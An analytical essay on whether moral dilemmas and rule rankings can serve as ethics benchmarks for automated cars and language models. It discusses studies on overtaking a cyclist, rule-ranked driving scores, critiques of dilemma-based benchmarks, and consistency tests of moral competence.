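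Under their standard, a car's driving should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform (treating similar situations alike), comfortable and explainable. The car also needs an order of priorities, for example safety first, traffic rules second and traffic flow third, and a way to judge when to break a rule and by how much. A car that waits all day behind a broken-down van because it won't cross a solid line would fail this test, even though it obeyed the rule. The European Commission's expert group also recommended considering when automated cars may break traffic rules, which Reed (2021) discusses.

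The proposal is a framework rather than a finished test. "Reasonable" is especially vague, because people can disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about dilemmas. A tester would have to turn each word into a measurement, and a worked case about overtaking a cyclist shows how much can go wrong in doing so.

### A cyclist, a solid line and four ways to drive

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used the case in two studies. In their study of reasons and principles, Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts first answered general questions about what should influence how a car plans a manoeuvre. They then watched a video in which a car carrying a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a slow cyclist. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.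 The researchers sorted the general answers into 13 categories of reasons, then matched the experts' reasons in the cyclist case to those categories. The experts consistently put safety first, and were flexible about the law when obeying it strictly would undermine something more important.

The other study, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), turned a similar case into a score. The cyclist rides at 5 kilometres an hour on a two-lane road with a limit of 30 and lanes 3.5 metres wide. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Three people have a stake in the decision. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and does not want a car following her for long.

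Each trajectory gets a score

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃),

where each *F* measures how well the trajectory fits one person's reasons, from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole manoeuvre. Each *w* is the weight on that person, and the weights add up to 1. *B* is a balance factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when somebody's weight is 0.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Overtaking with the large gap scored highest when the cyclist had most of the weight, and staying behind did when the policymaker had most of it. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

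The winning manoeuvre, passing the cyclist closely, is strange because the opposite lane is empty and the car could give her plenty of room. Experts who put safety first would hardly choose it. The formulas suggest why it won. Assuming that distances are in metres and times in seconds, each metre over the line multiplies the policymaker's score at that moment by 0.82. The same factor applies to the cyclist's score for each metre the car is too close to her, and to her score or the driver's for each second of following beyond what that person will tolerate. The car can be at most about 3.5 metres over the line, so breaking the law by crossing it never pushes the policymaker's score below about 0.5. But ten seconds of following for too long reduces the driver's score to 0.14, and the cyclist's to 0.14 or less. The formulas penalise a second's delay as much as the loss of a metre's clearance,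 and they contain no separate penalty for the risk of hitting the cyclist.

The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone, but it multiplies all four scores by the same number, so it cannot change which trajectory ranks first. If the driver had 98% of the weight and the others 1% each, every score would be low, but the driver's preferred trajectory would still rank first.

Suryana and colleagues say that the method is meant to expose conflicts between people's reasons, not to endorse breaking the law. They also accept that the formulas may misrepresent those reasons. A police officer, for example, might regard crossing the line as illegal, however far the car goes. The ordinary setting makes the error easy to see, because most people would agree that the car should leave more room. In the tunnel problem, nobody could tell from a surprising answer whether the scoring was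 at fault.

### Do people agree about ordinary cases?

Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević proposed replacing trolley cases with realistic traffic stories that vary the driver's character and intentions (the agent), whether she obeys the rules (the deed), and what happens (the consequence). A 2025 study described by Shipman (2025) tried this with written, low-stakes stories and found that all three factors affected philosophers' judgements.

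In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 457 ethicists. In one story, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. Participants read the stories or watched them as animated videos, then rated the moral acceptability of what the driver did from 1 to 10. The table gives the average change in the rating.

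| Change in the story | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a minor one | +1.97 | +0.13 |

Ethicists who favoured different moral theories did not differ significantly in how much weight they gave to each part. Cecchini and colleagues take this as support for programming cars around shared judgements. The finding is encouraging, but the table gives reason for caution about using such judgements as a standard. Readers gave higher ratings to drivers who broke the rule, while viewers preferred those who obeyed it, and the researchers have no compelling explanation for the difference. A car that stopped at the yellow light could therefore pass or fail depending on whether the raters had read the scenario or viewed it.

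Character, the strongest influence, is also the hardest to apply to a car. In a second experiment, 146 students watched videos on a 360-degree screen. The driver's character changed their ratings by about three points, while rules and outcomes each changed them by less than one. The drivers were all human, and the bad ones included an abusive parent, which has no equivalent for a car. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's acceleration, braking and courtesy at junctions could make it seem kind or aggressive, but they have not yet tested this.

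### What a ranked list of rules can hide

The *ScenicRules* benchmark scores driving against 19 ranked rules instead of using stories. Avoiding collisions ranks near the top, followed by rules such as staying on the correct side of the road and leaving enough clearance. Progress and passenger comfort come last. The penalty for breaking a rule is 2^*m* points, where *m* is the number of rules below it, so breaking one rule always carries a larger penalty than breaking all the rules below it combined.

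To check the order, Chang and colleagues used an existing set of 92 traffic scenes in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. The rules matched people's preference about 81% of the time. That is close to the practical limit, because a typical person agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time. In one scene, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rules favoured swerving away, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had created the problem.

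The researchers then tested two simple driving programs in 200 common situations and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the program and the type of situation. The testing software searched for conditions that would make the programs fail, and even a minor breach counted, so these figures are not failure rates for real traffic.

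None of the 19 rules measures injury to the car's own occupants. In the tunnel problem, hitting the child would break one of the most important rules. Hitting the wall would break no collision rule, because those rules cover only other road users and vehicles, but it would take the car off the drivable part of the road, which presumably matters less. The benchmark would therefore favour killing the occupant, although its designers were not trying to settle that question and did not test it in their comparisons with human preferences.

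Ordinary cases can also fail to show whether the car itself ranks some people's safety above others'. A car that always protects its occupants and one that minimises deaths might overtake a cyclist on an empty road in the same way. To tell them apart, a tester has to make the occupants' safety conflict with the cyclist's, for example by adding an oncoming truck and leaving less room to pass.

Frank and colleagues concede that their own dilemmas exaggerate the decisions cars will face. They suggest another everyday case, in which a passenger with a serious medical condition needs to get somewhere quickly. A tester could vary how ill the passenger is and how many pedestrians are nearby, and record how fast the car drives. This would measure how much extra risk the car imposes on bystanders to help its occupant, without a scenario in which someone is certain to die. The result might not predict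 how the car would behave in an unavoidable crash if it then hands control to separate software, as Mbrice and colleagues intended for their driving policy.

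## Whether a dilemma can serve as a benchmark at all

Recording how fast a car drives with a sick passenger on board reveals something about its priorities, but it does not give the car a mark. Many researchers want a mark, and some of them treat a program as a successful piece of machine ethics if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix calls this a category mistake. The argument has four steps:

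1. To benchmark a system's ethics, a tester needs cases with correct answers and a way of measuring how closely the system's answers match them.
2. Philosophers build dilemmas so that intuitions or theories conflict. A dilemma therefore has no correct answer.
3. Testers who use dilemmas anyway must put something else in place of the correct answer, usually what most people chose.
4. A high score therefore shows that the system agrees with those people, not that it is ethical.

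LaCroix contrasts this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If a program names the main object correctly in 85% of them, it is wrong about the other 15%, because there is a fact about what each photograph shows.

The second premise depends on a view of what thought experiments are for. A philosopher changes the details of a case until people's reactions change, and looks for an explanation. LaCroix thinks the result is always conditional. If you would turn the trolley but not push the man off the footbridge, some principle explains the difference. The thought experiment gives no grounds for saying that somebody who would do both is wrong.

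LaCroix's premise that a dilemma has no right answer by design is too strong. LaCroix also writes, more cautiously, that a dilemma has no clear solution. That is a different claim, because a dilemma could have a right answer that nobody yet knows, as Crisp thought the tunnel problem might. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that if philosophers established that utilitarianism was correct, testers could use dilemmas to validate machines. This concession is hard to reconcile with the charge that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. No discovery could make it possible to answer a question that rests on a category mistake, such as what colour the number seven is. If a discovery in moral theory could make dilemmas markable, the problem is that testers lack knowledge, not that they have made a category mistake.

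The argument still holds after this correction, because its second premise only has to be that nobody is entitled to treat one answer as correct. That is true of the tunnel problem. It is less clear that it is true of every trolley case, since large majorities in surveys say they would pull the switch to save five people.

Anti-realists, who deny that there are objective moral facts, can instead reply that without such facts, agreement with people may be the best measure of ethics anyone can have. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers often present agreement with a survey as something more. The complaint is therefore mainly about how results are labelled. It would apply to a manufacturer that presented language models' distance from human averages as an "ethics rating", but it largely does not apply to Takemoto, who reported that distance without claiming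 that the averages were a universal moral standard.

### Could any benchmark measure ethics?

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) extend the argument from dilemmas to every possible benchmark of ethics. They draw mainly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Anyone who publishes an answer key for ethics assumes that moral facts exist and that its writers know them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that all such claims are false. If either group is right, there are no moral facts for an answer key to record.

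LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that engineers might be able to test a program's ethics without moral facts, just as they can train a program to distinguish unicorns from horses and zebras although unicorns do not exist. They reply that the engineers can check the unicorn program against real pictures, and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn. Without moral facts, a tester would have data only about preferences, values or conventions.

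With this reply they concede more than they intend, because it implies that agreement is enough for a usable answer key. Teachers mark arithmetic without settling whether numbers exist. Similarly, people with opposite views in metaethics agree that a car should not run over a child when it could easily steer around her, and a tester can mark a car on that. On some of the views that LaCroix and Luccioni list, morality is also a matter of social convention, so measuring agreement with the convention is measuring ethics. The metaethical step is a good reason for testers to state what they count as correct, but it does not show that testing is impossible.

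LaCroix and Luccioni have a separate argument that would apply even if everyone knew the moral facts. The real world contains a potentially infinite number of situations, most of them rare, and no set of examples can cover them all. As companies deploy more systems, some of these rare situations will occur. A car can kill somebody in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program can only lose a game.

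Dilemmas can cover only a few of the situations a vehicle or robot will meet. This is a sound reason for caution about external validity, but it does not prove that dilemmas cannot serve as benchmarks. The ordinary driving test also covers very few of the situations a new driver will meet, and examiners still learn something from it. When mistakes can be fatal, testers should use more cases and make more modest claims about the results.

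Agreed answers can also be wrong. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) examined ETHICS, which they describe as probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical capabilities of language models. Both trained as philosophers, and they relabelled 100 items from each of its three theory-based categories. Each item on utilitarianism pairs two scenarios, one of which is supposed to be more pleasant. The reviewers disagreed with the official label for 19% of these pairs and found that 17% needed more context. Of the items on duty-based ethics, 18% did not test ethics, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible.

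They also object that the categories do not measure what their names suggest. Utilitarians need not value only pleasure, and some follow rules, so we cannot tell which theory a model follows from whether it recognises a pleasant scenario or obeys a rule. This is a failure of construct validity. The sample was small, and a disagreement over labels does not show who was right. But better writing and checking could correct most of these faults, so they are weak evidence that no ethics benchmark could work.

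### Saying whose values a score measures

LaCroix and Luccioni propose that researchers ask how well a system fits a stated set of values, and whose values those are, rather than how ethical the system is. They imagine a company that trains a car on the Moral Machine's data, scores it on the same data and advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's. Under their proposal, the company could say only that its car agrees with the average user of the Moral Machine website. A customer could then ask who those users were and why their opinions should decide whom a car hits.

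The companies that choose the benchmarks also have their own interests. Customers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, so a manufacturer could profit from a test that scores this behavior as ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni add that companies have great influence on the research. They point to an analysis of 100 highly cited machine learning papers, 79% of which had authors with corporate ties.

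Researchers could start naming the values behind a benchmark now, with little effort, and this would make scores less misleading. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin agree that such benchmarks make sense only relative to stated values and contexts. But naming the values does not help a regulator decide which ones to require. LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that this question remains, and think AI researchers have neglected it. They call values "unambiguously relative", but the same car's decisions affect both occupants and pedestrians, whose values may differ.

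### Cases that are easy for people

Bjørgen and colleagues defended some dilemmas as benchmarks four years before LaCroix's paper. They considered dilemmas from moral philosophy less interesting for this purpose, because nobody would expect a machine to compare ethical theories. Its developers would already have chosen a theory for it or trained it to recognise ethical options.

Bjørgen and colleagues preferred common-sense dilemmas, which are hard only for machines, like those used to test the unmanned aircraft. In one, a system has to choose between baking its user a cake and killing the user. The two options are morally equivalent to a program that has not been taught otherwise, so they still call this a dilemma. LaCroix's argument does not apply to this case because it has an agreed answer, but defending such cases does not defend the tunnel problem.

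Dennis and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, give more useful examples, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its task to stop a child from falling down the stairs, or whether a healthcare system will put a patient's welfare above its designers' sponsorship deals with drug companies. They think people considering such machines care more about this basic competence than about hard dilemmas. A tester can score these cases, and a failure would be alarming. But good systems may soon pass all of them, and the test would then no longer be useful for ranking them.

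Bjørgen and colleagues also recommend dilemmas that only a machine can face. Terrorists have hijacked lorries and driven them into crowds. Software could prevent this by taking control from the driver whenever people are in the lorry's path. But robbers could then stop any lorry by standing in front of it, and overpower the driver. The dilemma is when the software should take over.

There is no agreed right answer to the lorry case. Bjørgen and colleagues suggest that such cases can indicate how good a machine's ethical reasoning is, and also which theory or values it follows. A tester can find out which values a machine follows without knowing the right answer, but needs a standard to judge how good its reasoning is, and Bjørgen and colleagues do not supply one. LaCroix's argument therefore applies to grading the lorry case as much as to grading the trolley problem.

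In their conclusion, they allow philosophers' dilemmas again, to "showcase" a system's advanced abilities, but don't explain how anyone would score the answers. They also use the tunnel problem to show how to write a dilemma in a form machines can process. LaCroix and Luccioni are therefore only partly unfair when they cite the paper as a defence of trolley-style benchmarks.

### The tunnel problem as a graded item

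In that demonstration, Bjørgen and colleagues try to grade the tunnel problem. They describe each option by eight features, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The occupant, whom they call Sarah, is the car's user. Four features are 0 for both options, and the table gives the other four.

| Feature | Drive on | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the user | 0 | 1 |
| Harms a person | 1 | 0 |
| Harms property | 0 | 1 |
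| Violates the user's autonomy | 1 | 1 |

A grader needs a rule for turning these numbers into a correct answer. The simplest rule is to count the ones, which gives two for driving on and three for swerving. Driving on would then be correct, and a car that saved the child would be marked wrong. The damage to property decides the result, because the harm to Sarah and the harm to the child cancel out.

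Bjørgen and colleagues also wrote the case in Prolog, a logic programming language. In that version, swerving violates only the duty not to harm the user, and driving on violates only the duty not to harm a person. Counting violations the same way now gives a tie, although the crash has not changed.

They do not propose counting, and they say a system can work out the best action only once it has a formal version of an ethical theory. But the tester would have to choose that theory too, and the car's score would depend on the choice.

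### The same case as a probe

A tester can also use the tunnel problem as a probe, to learn a system's priorities without marking them right or wrong. This requires several versions of the case. Suppose car A never leaves its lane, car B minimises expected deaths and stays in its lane if the options tie, and car C protects its occupant unless her risk of dying is below 20%.

| Version of the case | Car A | Car B | Car C |
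|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Two children in the road | Drives on | Swerves | Drives on |
| Sarah has a 90% chance of surviving the wall | Drives on | Swerves | Swerves |
| An empty verge instead of the wall | Drives on | Swerves | Swerves |

If the original case were graded, all three cars would get the same mark, either full marks or none. The version with two children distinguishes car B from the others, and improving Sarah's chances distinguishes car A from car C. The tester can thus learn a good deal about each car's priorities without deciding what they should be.

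The version with the empty verge has an agreed answer. Car A kills a child it could have avoided at no risk to anyone, which is wrong on any plausible view. A series of cases can therefore contain both probes and graded items, as long as the tester reports them separately. A combined score would depend partly on answers that nobody can mark right or wrong.

Researchers already use dilemmas to probe language models. Dennis and colleagues describe DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday conflicts with two possible actions each. The dataset lists the values that each action would serve or damage, but labels neither action as definitively right. A model's choices show which values it tends to favour.

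The study also compared the models' preferences with principles that OpenAI and Anthropic had published for their own models. This again grades the models, but against a clear standard: whether they behave as their developers say they should. Carmakers could likewise publish their cars' priorities and let testers check whether the cars follow them. This would satisfy LaCroix and Luccioni's demand to know whose values a test measures, and a car that broke its manufacturer's rules would fail for a reason that people with different moral views could accept.

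A probe still needs stable answers, but Llama 2's answers changed when Oh and Demberg relabelled the Moral Machine's cases. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and settings of every test, and repeating it to measure how far the system has drifted. This is necessary because answers can also change after a software update, as when Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its choice between passengers and pedestrians.

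### Finding out which priorities are right

Once a probe has revealed a car's priorities, people still have to decide whether those priorities are good. Keeling thinks trolley cases can help with this, however rare or unrealistic they are. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill the motorcyclist and save the crowd.

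If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would be required to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake instead, which suggests that the difference between causing a death and allowing one also matters. Real crashes can involve that difference even if none resembles this one.

Keeling gives a similar answer to critics who object that real cars face risks, not certain outcomes. Before a car can weigh outcomes by their probability, somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is. Cases with certain outcomes help with that decision because they leave probability out. This answer is persuasive but limited, because the cases do not help decide how to trade a small risk to many people against a large risk to one.

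LaCroix could accept much of this, since philosophers designed the cases to explore principles. But Keeling also needs verdicts on cases to count as evidence. He rejects the view that only harm matters partly because it would require a surgeon to kill one patient and give the organs to five others. If there were only intuitions and explanations of them, as LaCroix maintains, the verdict that the surgeon acts wrongly would not show the view to be false. Keeling is more convincing here, because nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, and that is a reason to doubt a theory on which the killing is right. The verdict about the motorcyclist is weaker evidence, especially if the crowd is large.

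Keeling's defence of trolley cases does not extend to scoring cars on them. He distinguishes an account of what makes an action right from a procedure for deciding what to do. He thinks trolley cases can contribute to the account, which engineers, philosophers and others could then use to design cars. He rejects turning the cases into collision algorithms such as Leben's, because a car cannot be certain of each person's chance of survival and because explicit rules fit badly with software that learns from data. He calls this objection decisive. A test that scores a car on whether it gives the approved output for each dilemma uses the cases in much the same way as those algorithms do.

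### Marking the reasons instead of the verdict

Dennis and colleagues still want a shared benchmark for machine ethics, and hope that it would speed up progress as ImageNet did for image recognition. They identify four challenges that existing tests have not met, which amount to conditions for a good one:

- It states which ability it tests, such as judging options or choosing between them.
- It states whether the machine will act on the answer or advise a person who will.
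- It identifies the morally important features of each case, and examines the machine's reasons.
- It allows a range of acceptable outcomes where there is no single correct one.

Testers could meet the first two conditions just by describing their tests more carefully. The last condition prevents them from failing a car for a defensible choice. But both choices in the tunnel problem are defensible, so every car would pass, and testers could give cars different marks only for the reasons behind their choices.

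Dennis and colleagues argue that someone who disagrees with a machine's choice may still concede that the machine made it competently, if she can see which theory or order of priorities it followed. Suppose one car drives on to protect Sarah and another drives on to avoid damaging the wall. Both would get the same mark if a test scored only their choices, but a test that scored their reasons could fail the second car, and few people would object.

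People agree about what counts as a reason more often than they agree about the verdict. Everyone accepts that Sarah's life and the child's life both matter, but they disagree about which should come first. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence in a similar way, scoring language models on how well they identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when information is missing.

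A tester could mark most of these without needing a correct verdict. For example, a system advising on the tunnel problem might earn credit for asking how fast the car was going, which Millar never says. Weighting is harder to mark. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Kilov and colleagues use ethicists' answers as the baseline, but ethicists also disagree about how much weight each consideration in a dilemma deserves.

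Some machines also have no suitable reasons to grade. Dennis and colleagues mention a military system that follows the laws of war, which protect cultural heritage sites without deriving that rule from a more basic moral value. A neural network that steers a car may produce no reasons at all. Language models produce fluent reasons, but these do not always match their choices, as GPT-5.2's answers about the four men and four women showed.

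### Changes that should and should not matter

Haas and colleagues address this problem in a 2026 *Nature* paper on evaluating moral competence in language models. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, summarises their approach on its news site (UAB Reporter, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model trained on the standard dilemmas and commentary on them can perform well by imitation. The researchers therefore recommend new questions that models cannot have seen, designed to prevent them from succeeding by guessing what the questioner wants to hear.

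They also recommend varying each question in both morally relevant and morally irrelevant ways. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should be able to change its answer when the surprise party is added, but not when only the day changes. Its answer should also stay the same when the question's format changes, yet the researchers cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice.

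Testing for consistency is the best available reply to LaCroix, because it lets a tester grade some answers to a dilemma without knowing which option is right. A car should make the same choice at the tunnel on Tuesday as it did on Monday if nothing else has changed. If it swerves to save one child, it should also swerve to save two. A car that fails either check has a fault, whichever moral theory is correct.

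The method still depends on agreement about which changes matter. It is easy to agree that the day of the week should not affect the car's choice, but people disagree about age. The German code forbids a car to take age into account in an unavoidable accident, while most of the Moral Machine's users who adjusted the sliders favoured the young. A tester who swapped the child for an adult would have to decide whether age should matter before judging whether a change in the car's behaviour was a mistake.

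A consistent system can also have bad values. A car that always spared executives over homeless people would pass every check unless the tester had listed social status as irrelevant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring competence by structural conditions alone, without comparing models with people, but it treats competence as something to establish before anyone chooses the values a system should have. That order makes sense because debating a system's priorities is of little use if they aren't stable.

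Haas and colleagues do not think a test can overcome moral disagreement between cultures. According to UAB Reporter, they suggest that the world may need an international effort to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. For a chatbot, that might mean adapting its advice to the user. For a car, someone would have to decide whether its priorities should change when it crosses a border, and whose evaluation applies when its occupant and the pedestrian in front of it come from different countries.
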